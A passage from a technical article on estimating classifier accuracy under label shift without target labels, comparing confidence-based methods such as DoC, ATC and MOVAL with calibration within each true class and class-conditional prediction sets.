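If $c_1 \neq c_0$, mean confidence determines $q_1$, and eliminating $q_1$ gives accuracy as a linear function of mean confidence:

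$$A(q) = a_0 + \beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[S] - c_0\bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{c_1 - c_0}$$

A regression on the resampled datasets can estimate this line. DoC-Feat assumes that the slope β is 1, which is true only when the two class gaps are equal.

A hypothetical classifier has accuracy 0.95 and mean confidence 0.93 on class 0, and accuracy 0.75 and mean confidence 0.83 on class 1. Class 1 makes up 20% of the source data, where overall accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.91, so temperature scaling and DoC-Feat make no correction to mean confidence. If class 1 grows to 60%, mean confidence drops by four percentage points to 0.87, but accuracy drops by eight to 0.83. The regression has a slope of −0.20/−0.10 = 2, so it doubles the drop in confidence and gives the correct accuracy of 0.83.

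The slope also multiplies sampling noise. With 1,000 target inputs whose confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15, mean confidence has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and a slope of 2 doubles that to about one point. If the class confidences differed by 0.01 instead of 0.10, the slope would be 20 and the standard error of the estimate would be nearly ten points.

In the two-score example, the class confidences are equal, so mean confidence is 0.9 on every resampled dataset. DoC is therefore always zero, and a regression on it predicts the same value for every dataset, although the true accuracy changes.

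With more than two classes, one number can't determine the class frequencies. Suppose classes A, B and C have mean confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. A target made up entirely of B has a mean confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6. A target split evenly between A and C has the same mean confidence but an accuracy of 0.8, so no function of mean confidence can give the correct accuracy for both targets.

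A regression can be exact for every set of class frequencies only if the class accuracies are a linear function of the class confidences, $a_y = \alpha + \beta c_y$ for every y. Otherwise it fits an average relation that depends on the class frequencies the developers chose when they resampled.

### Average thresholded confidence

ATC replaces the average of the confidences with a count. On the source data, it finds a threshold t such that the share of inputs with confidence above t equals the accuracy:

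$$P(S > t) = P(C = 1)$$

ATC estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs with confidence above the same threshold t. If a model is right on 91% of source inputs, ATC sets t so that 91% of source inputs have confidence above it. If only 85% of target inputs have confidence above t, the estimated target accuracy is 85%.

The threshold doesn't have to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Removing the correct predictions above t from both sides of the equation leaves

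$$P(S > t,\ C = 0) = P(S \le t,\ C = 1)$$

Wrong predictions above the threshold are therefore as common as correct predictions below it. These errors cancel in the total but don't necessarily cancel within each class.

Let $u_y$ be the share of examples truly of class y with confidence above t. Whether an input's confidence exceeds t depends only on the input, so $u_y$ stays fixed under label shift by the lemma of Lipton and colleagues. It takes the place of $c_y$ in the decomposition of the error:

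$$\text{error of ATC} = \sum_y q_y\,(u_y - a_y)$$

The sum is zero at the source frequencies and moves away from zero when classes with unequal values of $u_y - a_y$ change in frequency. A class has a positive value if the model makes more high-confidence mistakes than low-confidence correct predictions on that class.

In the hypothetical classifier above, suppose that 94% of class 0 and 79% of class 1 lie above the threshold.

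| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Source, 20% class 1 | Target, 60% class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Share above threshold | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

ATC overestimates the target accuracy by two points, while mean confidence overestimates it by four, because the share of inputs above the threshold differs more between the classes than mean confidence does. For other classifiers, ATC can have the larger error. In the two-score example, every confidence is 0.9, so either all inputs are above the threshold or none are. ATC's estimate can therefore only be 0% or 100%. The closer one to the source accuracy of 90% is 100%, which is ten points too high on the source and 25 points too high when class 1 makes up 80% of the target.

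According to Kivimäki and colleagues, ATC was more accurate than mean confidence and DoC-Feat in the experiments that introduced it, but those experiments did not include the regression form of DoC. They add that researchers tested these methods on datasets of thousands of inputs, while monitoring often has only hundreds. On small samples, the share of inputs above ATC's threshold is noisier than mean confidence. With 100 inputs and an estimate of 90%, the share has a standard deviation of three points, compared with 1.5 for mean confidence if the individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15.

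However well a method uses the model's outputs, it still has to assume what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the two-score model gives a score of 0.9 to 56% of target inputs and 0.1 to the rest. If label shift caused the change, class 1 has grown to 80% and accuracy has fallen to 75%. If covariate shift caused it and the scores still give the right probabilities, accuracy is still 90%. The unlabelled outputs are the same in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which introduced ATC, makes the general point that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift.

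### A parameter for each predicted class

A single parameter can't correct the opposite errors that Li and colleagues found in predictions of common and rare classes. In 2022 they proposed a version of each method that treats each predicted class separately.

Let $n_j$ be the number of source examples that the model predicts as class j. The temperature for predicted class j is

$$T_j = \arg\min_{T} \left|\, \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i:\, \hat y_i = j} S_T(x_i) - \text{precision}_j \,\right|$$

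For DoC, the amount to subtract from each prediction of class j is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i:\, \hat y_i = j} S(x_i) - \text{precision}_j$$

and for ATC, the threshold is

$$t_j = \arg\min_{t} \left|\, \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i:\, \hat y_i = j} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) > t] - \text{precision}_j \,\right|$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On the target, each input uses the parameter of its predicted class. The true class would be unavailable there. Li and colleagues call the quantity they match the accuracy of class j, but they calculate it over predictions of j, so it is precision and not the class accuracy $a_j$.

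Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed together with temperature scaling, also has separate parameters for each class but uses them differently. It replaces each logit $z_k$ with

$$w_k z_k + b_k$$

and fits all the weights and biases together by minimising the negative log-likelihood. *probly* notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which every weight is 1/T and every bias is zero. Every input uses the parameters of all the classes, so vector scaling can change which class has the largest probability. If developers keep the original predictions, they have to average the new probabilities of those predictions instead of the new maxima.

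The likelihood fit also imposes a different condition. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each bias is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f_k(X)] = p_k$$

The model's average probability for each class then equals the frequency of that class in the source data. This doesn't ensure that confidence matches accuracy for any group of predictions.

Separate parameters need enough examples of every predicted class. If a model predicts a rare class only ten times in the source data, chance alone can move the measured precision by more than ten points. In 2026, Li and colleagues released MOVAL, a software tool that extends their method, and added a way to pool small classes. A group b of classes shares one temperature, which minimises

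$$\left|\, \sum_{j \in b} n_j \bigl(\text{confidence}_j - \text{precision}_j\bigr) \right|$$

where $\text{confidence}_j$ is the mean scaled confidence of predictions of class j. By default, MOVAL groups classes that the model predicts about equally often. With one class per group, this is the class-specific method, and with all classes in one group it is ordinary temperature scaling. Pooling reduces noise, but errors of opposite sign can again cancel within a group.

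Li and colleagues recommend pooling when some classes have fewer than a few dozen validation examples. They also recommend it after training with methods that favour rare classes, because these can change the predicted probabilities so much that separate parameters become unstable. For stable results without pooling, they suggest about 60 examples per class. Even with 60 predictions, each measured precision has a standard deviation of about five percentage points if the true precision is 0.8.

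### Results on images and medical scans

The 2022 paper tested the methods on four tasks. Li and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 class imbalance and applied 95 corruptions to the test images. For skin lesions, they trained on 70% of the seven-class HAM10000 dataset and validated on the rest. The targets were 38 artificially corrupted versions of the validation images and six datasets from other institutions. In the other two tasks, networks outlined stroke lesions in brain scans and the prostate in pelvic scans.

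The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate in percentage points. An arrow leads from the single-parameter version to the class-specific version, and an asterisk marks a difference with p below 0.05.

| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | DoC | ATC | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 31.3 | 5.7 → 5.5 | 10.8 → 9.4* | 4.6 → 2.8* | 3.8 |
| Skin lesions, corrupted | 12.3 | 3.9 → 3.7 | 4.6 → 4.5 | 3.4 → 3.3 | 4.2 |
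| Skin lesions, other institutions | 20.1 | 12.1 → 11.9 | 15.3 → 14.7* | 7.1 → 5.8 | 13.6 |
| Brain lesions, altered scans | 35.6 | 9.7 → 1.6* | 4.2 → 1.3* | 30.4 → 1.6* | 11.4 |
| Prostate, altered scans | 8.7 | 3.7 → 3.0* | 3.7 → 3.5* | 8.6 → 1.1* | 4.8 |
| Prostate, other institutions | 18.7 | 9.2 → 7.8* | 13.9 → 12.1* | 16.7 → 4.3* | 11.2 |

In classification, most of the improvement over raw mean confidence came from the first parameter. On CIFAR-10, a single temperature reduced the error from 31.3 to 5.7 points, and ten temperatures reduced it only to 5.5. Separate thresholds helped more, reducing ATC's error from 4.6 to 2.8 points.

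Vector scaling had an error of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, which was smaller than that of class-specific temperature scaling, but its errors were larger on the other tasks. One likely reason for its advantage on CIFAR-10 is that its biases can raise the probabilities of classes that were rare in training to match those classes' frequencies in the validation data. Class-specific temperatures can't do this because they don't move probability towards any particular class.

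The evidence on skin lesions is weaker. Only one of the six differences between the single-parameter and class-specific versions was significant, and it was 0.6 points. The 18% improvement in classification under natural shifts reported in the paper's abstract matches the drop from 7.1 to 5.8 points for ATC, which wasn't significant. With only six target datasets, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

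These six datasets also differ from the source in class frequencies. Ordinary moles make up 67% of HAM10000, melanomas 11% and basal cell carcinomas 5%. In BCN, a dataset from another institution, the shares are 34%, 23% and 23%. In VIE, another dataset, 99% of the images show ordinary moles. Both shifts are large, with a total variation distance from HAM10000 of about 0.36 for BCN and about 0.32 for VIE. The cameras and patients also differ, so the published averages don't show how much of the error came from each change.

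The large improvements in segmentation are in estimating the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, not accuracy. Li and colleagues fitted the parameters for the lesion or organ directly to the Dice coefficient. A single parameter fitted to accuracy mostly reflects the background, which fills nearly the whole scan and is easy to classify. The drop in ATC's error on brain lesions from 30.4 to 1.6 points therefore shows the benefit of fitting the quantity of interest separately from the background, but it is little evidence of how badly mean confidence estimates accuracy.

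### MOVAL and the test on the two rarest classes

Li and colleagues repeated the classification experiments in 2026 with CIFAR-100 and a seventh external skin dataset. Across the three tasks, class-specific parameters reduced the average error from 6.64 to 5.81 points. These averages cover four methods (temperature scaling, DoC, ATC, and ATC after temperature scaling) and four measures of confidence. Only one of the measures is the largest softmax probability. The others are based on the entropy of the probabilities, the sum of their squares, and the "energy", a smooth version of the largest logit.

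The next table gives the results for the largest softmax probability alone. Its last row comes from a separate test in which the target contained only the two classes that were rarest in training.

| Target | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | DoC | ATC | Temperature scaling, then ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 32.6 | 6.5 → 7.1 | 11.7 → 10.9 | 4.1 → 3.5 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
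| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 46.7 | 6.1 → 5.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 2.7 → 2.2 |
| Skin lesions, other institutions | 20.8 | 11.0 → 11.1 | 15.3 → 15.1 | 8.3 → 6.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two rarest classes | 57.0 | 28.8 → 27.4 | 36.1 → 34.1 | 23.1 → 15.7 | 21.5 → 14.3 |

Separate temperatures made the estimates slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and on skin lesions, while separate thresholds improved them on every target. The overall difference has a p-value of about $10^{-48}$, but this overstates the evidence because 190 of the 197 targets are corrupted versions of two test sets, and their errors are far from independent.

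The experiments with all ten or all 100 classes don't test label shift between source and target. Li and colleagues fitted the parameters on balanced CIFAR validation sets, and the test sets were also balanced, so the class frequencies matched and only the corruptions differed. A developer who sets aside a random part of an imbalanced dataset for validation would have few examples of the rare classes and would measure different precision than on a balanced set.

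The class frequencies did change in the test on the two rarest classes. Averaged over all methods and confidence measures, the error was 27.0 points with single parameters and 21.7 with class-specific ones. With the same 95 corruptions, the error of class-specific ATC rose from 3.5 points with all ten classes to 15.7 with the two rarest, and that of class-specific temperature scaling rose from 7.1 to 27.4. The smallest error in this test, 8.6 points, came from the energy measure without any correction. This was probably luck, since the same measure was off by 29.4 points with all ten classes.

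Li and colleagues also averaged several corrected estimates. This ensemble had an error of 3.09 points over the three classification tasks, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. They chose its components separately for each task and reported no result for it on the two rarest classes. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but if every component overestimates accuracy on a rare class, the average does too.

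MOVAL's estimates for individual classes had much larger errors than its estimates of overall accuracy. With class-specific parameters, its estimates of class accuracy were off by 15.0 points on average, down from 20.4, and its estimates of precision by 27.0, down from 31.2. An estimate of overall accuracy can therefore be good even when the estimates for individual classes are far off, if the errors cancel at the given class frequencies.

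Under pure label shift, the class accuracies keep their source values, so they do not need to be estimated. MOVAL's estimates matter when the images change as well. For segmentation, class-specific parameters reduced the error in the estimated Dice coefficient from 12.9 to 4.7 points on heart scans, which the network processed slice by slice, and from 15.4 to 4.7 points on three-dimensional prostate and brain scans.

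### Why precision doesn't carry over

Some error remains under label shift because the class-specific parameters make the confidence of predictions of class j equal the precision of those predictions on the source. When the class frequencies change, the predictions of class j contain a different mix of true classes, so their precision changes, unlike class accuracy.

In the two-score example, both predicted classes have a precision of 0.90 on the source, which equals their confidence. The class-specific temperatures are therefore 1, the amounts $d_j$ are zero, and neither correction changes anything. When class 1 grows from 26% to 50% of the data, the odds that a prediction of class 1 is right rise by a factor of

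$$\frac{0.50/0.26}{0.50/0.74} \approx 2.85$$

and the odds for class 0 fall by the same factor. Precision becomes 0.962 for class 1 and 0.760 for class 0. The model predicts class 1 for 36% of the inputs, so its accuracy is 0.36 × 0.962 + 0.64 × 0.760 = 0.833. The corrected estimate is still 0.90.

The test on the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes is an extreme case. The target contains only those two classes, so every prediction of the other eight is wrong and their precision is zero. But their parameters still reflect the precision measured on balanced data. If, for example, the network assigns 40% of the images to those eight classes and the estimated accuracy of these predictions averages 0.6, they inflate the overall accuracy estimate by 24 percentage points. Predictions of the two rare classes can offset only a little of this, because their precision was probably already high on the source.

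Class-specific corrections can widen the class gaps, because matching precision only makes the weighted sum of those gaps zero at the source frequencies. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 are from a rare class. The model recognises 50 of them with confidence 0.8 and misses the other 50 with confidence 0.9. Its predictions of the rare class are underconfident by 0.109, and its predictions of the common class are overconfident by 0.019.

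| Correction | Gap, truly rare | Gap, truly common | Error when the rare class is half of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.350 | −0.025 | +0.162 |
| DoC with one parameter | +0.338 | −0.038 | +0.150 |
| DoC with one parameter per predicted class | +0.395 | −0.044 | +0.176 |

The class-specific version raises confidence by 0.109 on the 50 rare cases that the model recognises and lowers it by 0.019 on the 50 it misses. Mean confidence on the rare class therefore rises, although it was already 35 points too high. The correction is correct for each group of predictions on the source data, but it gives a worse estimate than the single-parameter correction once the rare class becomes common.

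This doesn't have to happen with more classes. The rarest CIFAR-10 classes were ships and trucks. Networks probably mistake many of the trucks for cars and many of the ships for aeroplanes, because cars and aeroplanes were the two most common classes in training. On balanced validation data, such mistakes lower the precision of "car" and "aeroplane", so class-specific parameters reduce the confidence of those predictions in particular, while a single parameter spreads the reduction over all predictions. This could explain why separate parameters helped on the two rarest classes. If so, they might help less with an imbalanced validation set, where trucks would be too rare to lower the precision of "car" much.

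Li and colleagues say that MOVAL has the advantage of being robust to label shift because it tracks performance separately for each class. Their test supports a modest version of this claim, since the error fell by only about a fifth in one experiment on one dataset. Tracking performance by true class would give robustness, but MOVAL tracks it by predicted class.

They also qualify the claim, writing that MOVAL generally works best when the class frequencies match those in the validation data, because its parameters are closely tied to the confusion matrix. They advise manual review or more labelling when the estimated frequencies differ substantially. Under label shift, though, the confusion matrix stays the same, and the parameters become outdated because precision changes.

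## What calibration within each true class would require

Because precision changes under label shift, a correction must match confidence to accuracy within each true class to keep working at new class frequencies. Most classifiers allow scores that do this, but these scores usually conflict with ordinary calibration, and constructing them requires labelled examples of every class.

### The condition, and why nothing weaker is enough

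A model meets *true-class calibration* if its mean confidence equals its accuracy among the examples of each true class:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y = y] = \Pr(C = 1 \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every class } y$$

Calibration within each true class requires $c_y = a_y$ for every class $y$, so every class gap $g_y$ is zero. Under label shift, mean confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy at every set of class frequencies if and only if this condition holds.

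The proof uses the error formula $e(q) = \sum_y q_y g_y$. If every gap $g_y$ is zero, the sum is zero for any class frequencies q. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every q, it is zero for a target that consists only of class y. That target has $q_y = 1$ and all other frequencies zero, so the sum equals $g_y$, and $g_y$ must be zero. The same argument applies to every class.

The result also applies to targets that mix classes, as most real ones do. The error is linear in q, so with two classes it is a straight line in $q_1$, and if it is zero at two points it is zero everywhere. If mean confidence exactly matches accuracy when 2% of patients have pneumonia and when 3% do, it also matches when 90% do. With K classes, the error must be zero at K linearly independent sets of frequencies to be zero everywhere. Developers who expect only small changes in frequency therefore still need mean confidence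 to equal accuracy within each class for an exact estimate, although a small change keeps the error small even when this condition fails.

Approximate calibration within each true class is also useful. If mean confidence is within two percentage points of accuracy in every true class, it is within two points of accuracy on any target.

True-class calibration only concerns averages, which are enough for estimating accuracy. A stronger condition requires that, within every true class, a share s of the predictions made with confidence s are correct, for every s. By the same argument, a model needs to meet this condition to stay confidence calibrated at all class frequencies. The mirror-image classes of Podkopaev and Ramdas meet it.

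### The conflict with ordinary calibration

For a calibrated score with two classes, the η(1−η) identity gives $p_1 g_1$ as the difference between two terms. The gaps are therefore zero only if the terms are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta);\ \eta < \tfrac12\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta);\ \eta > \tfrac12\bigr]$$

Both terms are zero for a perfect classifier, and symmetry makes them equal for mirror-image classes.

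The terms can also be equal by coincidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives a score of 0.1 to 70% of inputs and 0.7 to the other 30%. Both terms are 0.063. Class 1 makes up 28% of the data. The model's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75 on class 1 and 0.875 on class 0, so mean confidence equals accuracy at any class frequencies.

Recalibrating the model would break this match between mean confidence and accuracy within each class. If the two classes became equally common and developers recalibrated the model on the new data, the scores would change to 0.22 and 0.86. The predictions and class accuracies would stay the same, but mean confidence on class 1 would rise to 0.84, which is 0.087 above accuracy. On the other class, it would be 0.087 below accuracy. The new scores would be correct for individual predictions at the new frequencies, but mean confidence would no longer match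 accuracy at all frequencies, as it did with the old scores.

A theorem about fair risk scores shows how severely a change in class frequencies limits calibration. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered a score applied to two groups of people, such as male and female patients. They required the score to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups among people with the condition, and likewise among people without it. They proved that a score can meet all three requirements only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups.

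Source and target can play the part of the two groups. Under label shift, a fixed score automatically has the same average within each true class on both. Call these averages $m_0$ and $m_1$. If the score is calibrated on a dataset, its overall average equals the share of class 1 there, so calibration on both datasets requires

$$(1-p_1)\,m_0 + p_1 m_1 = p_1, \qquad (1-q_1)\,m_0 + q_1 m_1 = q_1$$

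If $p_1$ and $q_1$ differ, the only solution is $m_0 = 0$ and $m_1 = 1$, which is perfect prediction. In the two-score example, $m_0 = 0.122$ and $m_1 = 0.654$. The average score on the source is 0.26, which matches the share of class 1, but when half of the target belongs to class 1, the average score is only 0.39.

An imperfect score therefore can't remain calibrated as a probability of class 1 when the class frequencies change. True-class calibration is a weaker requirement, because errors on predictions of class 1 may offset errors on predictions of class 0.

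More flexible recalibration doesn't lead to true-class calibration either. Li and colleagues observe that methods such as Dirichlet calibration can adjust each class differently, but fit all their parameters to one overall loss. Panchenko and colleagues argue that such methods also tend to treat all classes alike. In their account, long training arranges a network's last layer symmetrically across classes, which leaves mainly the overall scale of the logits to adjust, as a temperature does. Even without this tendency, a perfect fit to the source data would produce a fully calibrated score, which generally has class gaps.

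### Constructing a score that meets the condition

A simple way to meet the condition is to discard the model's confidences and give every prediction of class j the same value $b_j$. An example truly of class y receives the value $b_j$ with probability $M_{jy}$, so the average value over class y is $\sum_j M_{jy} b_j$. True-class calibration requires

$$\sum_j M_{jy}\, b_j = a_y \quad \text{for every class } y$$

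These are K equations in K unknowns, and developers can estimate every other quantity in them from labelled source data. On the target, let $r_j$ be the share of inputs that the model predicts as class j. Under label shift $r_j = \sum_y q_y M_{jy}$, so the average value is

$$\sum_j r_j\, b_j = \sum_y q_y \sum_j M_{jy}\, b_j = \sum_y q_y\, a_y$$

which is the target accuracy. The class frequencies $q_y$ appear in the proof, but nobody has to know them to compute the left side.

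In the two-score example, the model assigns 9/13 of class 1 and 1/37 of class 0 to class 1. The equations are

$$\tfrac{9}{13}\, b_1 + \tfrac{4}{13}\, b_0 = \tfrac{9}{13}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{37}\, b_1 + \tfrac{36}{37}\, b_0 = \tfrac{36}{37}$$

and the solution is $b_1 = 9/16$ and $b_0 = 63/64$, or about 0.563 and 0.984.

| Share of class 1, $q_1$ | Share predicted as class 1 | Average of the values $b_j$ | True accuracy | Mean confidence |
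|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (source) | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.50 | 0.360 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 0.80 | 0.559 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.900 |

At $q_1 = 0.26$, for instance, the average is 0.2 × 0.5625 + 0.8 × 0.9844 = 0.900.

The values look strange because predictions of both classes are right 90% of the time on the source. They differ because accuracy changes with the class frequencies. When the share of class 1 rises by one percentage point, accuracy falls by 0.281 points and the share of inputs predicted as class 1 rises by 0.665 points. Each additional prediction of class 1 must therefore lower the total by 0.281/0.665 = 27/64, which equals $b_0 - b_1$.

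Such values are useful only as averages. A doctor who read 0.56 as the reliability of a single prediction of class 1 would underestimate it, since 90% of such predictions are correct on the source. A hospital that sent the lowest values for review would check only predictions of class 1, which are no less reliable on the source than predictions of class 0. Although both class gaps fall to zero, the ECE, the usual measure of calibration error, rises on the source from zero to 0.2 × 0.3375 + 0.8 × 0.0844 = 0.135.

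The values don't even have to be possible probabilities. With two classes, the solution is

$$b_1 = \frac{a_0\,(2a_1 - 1)}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}, \qquad b_0 = \frac{a_1\,(2a_0 - 1)}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}$$

If a classifier's class accuracies add up to more than one, both values lie between 0 and 1 only if each class accuracy is at least one half. The hypothetical model that recognises half of its rare cases is exactly at this limit. Its predictions of the rare class get a value of 0, although 91% of them are correct. The brain-tumour networks trained on ten scans found only 41% of tumour points, so a prediction of "tumour" would get a value of about −0.44. Clipping the values to between 0 and 1 would bring back the class gaps.

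The construction also needs an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless $a_0 + a_1 = 1$, which happens when how often the model predicts each class doesn't depend on the true class. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) requires the same kind of dependence between prediction and true class to recover class frequencies. For the constant predictor, which always predicts class A, the equations would require $b_A$ to be both 1 and 0. If the matrix is nearly singular, a solution exists, but small errors in the matrix entries can change it greatly.

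Developers who want to keep some of the variation in the model's confidences can subtract an amount $d_j$ from each prediction of class j, as class-specific DoC does, but choose the amounts to cancel the class gaps:

$$\sum_j M_{jy}\, d_j = g_y \quad \text{for every class } y$$

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, this lowers confidence by 0.73 on predictions of the rare class and raises it by 0.03 on predictions of the common class. Class-specific DoC widened the gaps because it does the opposite, raising confidence on predictions of the rare class and lowering it on predictions of the common class.

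### Why developers can't simply subtract each class gap

If developers knew the true class of each target example, they could make the correction by subtracting $g_1$ from the confidence of every class 1 example and $g_0$ from the confidence of every class 0 example. But with those labels, they could also compute the accuracy directly.

Choosing the correction by predicted class instead of true class doesn't work, because each misclassified example then gets the correction for the wrong class. In the two-score example, subtracting 0.208 from the confidence of class 1 predictions and adding 0.073 to that of class 0 predictions gives an estimate of 0.917 on the source, where accuracy is 0.900. When half of the target belongs to class 1, the estimate is 0.872 and the accuracy is 0.833. The equations for $b_j$ and $d_j$ avoid this error because they include the rates at which the model confuses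 the classes.

### How many labelled examples it takes

All of these corrections depend on measurements within each true class, so the rarest class usually limits their precision. With $n_y$ validation examples of class y, the measured class accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_y(1-a_y)}{n_y}}$$

With 20 examples and a class accuracy of 0.69, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.10. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy has the same standard error in the two-score example, because the confidence is constant.

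The effect of a class's standard error on estimated overall accuracy is that error multiplied by the class's frequency in the target. An error of 0.10 in the accuracy of class 1 changes the estimate by half a percentage point if the class makes up 5% of the target, by five points if it makes up 50%, and by eight if it makes up 80%. The uncertainty is therefore largest when the rare class has become common, which is also when mean confidence most needs correcting.

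To reduce this contribution to two points at $q_1 = 0.8$, developers would need

$$n_1 = \frac{0.8^2 \times 0.69 \times 0.31}{0.02^2} \approx 340$$

examples of class 1. If they label source examples at random, that takes about 1,300 labels when class 1 makes up 26% of the source, but 340,000 in a clinic where 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. Searching for positive cases is much cheaper, and under label shift it does no harm, provided that the cases found are typical of their class.

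The calculation so far assumes that the target frequencies are known. The values $b_j$ can be computed without them, but errors in the measured confusion matrix then affect the estimate in two ways. If a validation sample makes the model look too accurate on class 1, the values also imply too small a share of class 1 in the target, and both errors raise the estimate. In the two-score example, this multiplies the contribution of class 1 by $1 + b_0 - b_1 = 1.42$. With 20 validation examples of class 1, the standard error at $q_1 = 0.8$ is then about 12 points instead of eight.

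In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) used estimated changes in class frequency to build prediction sets that should have contained the right class 90% of the time. With 100 labelled source examples and 100 unlabelled target examples, such noise made the sets contain it significantly less often, even though the estimates were unbiased. They propose computing an interval for every entry of the confusion matrix, then searching over all changes in frequency that these intervals allow, so that the result reflects the uncertainty.

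Pooling classes reduces the noise, at the price of some bias. Suppose ten classes have n validation examples each, and developers replace each measured gap with the average for all ten. For class y, this lowers the mean squared error if

$$(g_y - \bar g)^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{10}\Bigr)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the true gaps and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of S − C within a class, assumed equal for all ten. With 20 examples per class and the variance of the two-score example's class 1, pooling helps classes whose gap is within about ten percentage points of the average. With 500 examples, it helps only those within two points. Pooling is therefore reasonable for small classes and increasingly harmful as the data grow.

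The bias doesn't matter if developers weight the classes in a pool by their source frequencies and the whole pool becomes more common without changing its internal mix, because the differences between the gaps still cancel. They stop cancelling when one class becomes more common relative to another in the same pool. Pools therefore work best when they combine classes with similar gaps, or classes that tend to become more common together. MOVAL's default grouping, by number of predictions, doesn't ensure that the gaps are similar.

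If a class is missing from the validation data, neither pooling nor more sophisticated fitting can make up for its absence. Li and colleagues adjust the parameter for a class only if the validation set includes both examples that belong to that class and examples that the model predicts belong to it.

### Guarantees within each class without target labels

Prediction sets offer stronger guarantees than confidences. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that keeps its coverage within every true class under label shift. For each candidate class y, it scores how poorly an input fits that class and includes y in the set if the score is below a threshold for y. It sets this threshold so that about 90% of labelled source examples of class y score below it.

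Under label shift, a target example of class y has the same score distribution as those source examples, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. This gives

$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in \text{set} \mid Y = y\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every class } y$$

where α is the permitted error rate, here 10%. The guarantee holds exactly for finite samples, on average over the draw of the source examples, and it requires neither target labels nor estimated class frequencies. Since it holds within every class, it also holds for any mixture of classes, which makes it the counterpart of true-class calibration for prediction sets.

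The method does not need to know the true class because it tests every candidate class against that class's own threshold. The true class is always among the candidates, so it is always tested against the right threshold. A confidence is a single number, so it does not allow a separate test for each class.

Calibrating within each true class produces larger prediction sets when classes overlap, and it requires dividing the labelled data into K parts, one per class. At α = 0.1, a class needs at least nine examples. With fewer, the method has to include that class in every set. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) instead estimates the change in class frequencies from the confusion matrix and accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate when setting the thresholds.

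These guarantees depend on label shift. Han and Qu (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift*, considered shifts in which the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels may both change. They assumed a fixed score that is not constant over the target inputs for at least one class. They proved that no method without target labels can guarantee coverage within each class for every possible target while keeping its sets close to the smallest possible size, even if it knows the full distribution of labelled source data and of unlabelled target inputs.

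The proof compares two targets with the same inputs. A group of inputs that fit class c poorly belongs entirely to class c in the first target and not at all in the second. Without target labels, a method has to treat both cases alike. If it includes class c often enough to be valid in the first case, its sets are needlessly large in the second, but if it leaves class c out, its coverage of that class is too low in the first. Including every class in every set is always valid, but such sets don't help identify the label.

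Han and Qu also calculated how many target labels would solve the problem. To guarantee coverage and bring each class's threshold within ε of the ideal one, the number of labelled target examples per class has to grow in proportion to

$$\frac{\log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and this many are also enough, up to a constant factor. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels, whereas going from ten classes to 100 only doubles the number per class. A revised version, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, spells out the conditions. The target examples are independent, the number from each class is fixed in advance, and α and the required certainty are held constant. The upper bound also needs a continuous score whose density near the threshold does not become too small, and the lower bound applies to the hardest cases for methods that set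 one threshold per class.

Guaranteeing with 95% certainty that all of 60 classes have 90% coverage requires at least 74 labelled target examples per class for every threshold to be finite. Labelling examples at random requires more labels. In a simulation with 345 classes and a 10-to-1 imbalance, an average of 91 labels per class (about 31,000 in total) still left 59% of the classes without a finite threshold.

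These results concern prediction sets, so they don't establish how many labels an accuracy estimate needs. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right class, and a set with three classes can cover an example that the model misclassifies. But the same obstacle applies to estimating accuracy when the type of shift is unknown. Li and colleagues accept this limit for MOVAL, and recommend using a small labelled target sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

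Han and Qu's experiments show how much source labels can help when label shift doesn't hold. They tested a classifier that recognises 60 human actions from body movements on people it had not seen in training. With a single threshold, the prediction sets contained the right action 88% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time for the worst action. Using a separate threshold for each action, set on source data, raised the worst action's coverage to 77% but increased the average set size from 3.9 to 4.7 actions. When the recordings came from a different sensor, both methods covered the right action only about 50% of the time overall, and close to 0% of the time for the worst action.

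## Estimating accuracy from class accuracies and estimated class frequencies

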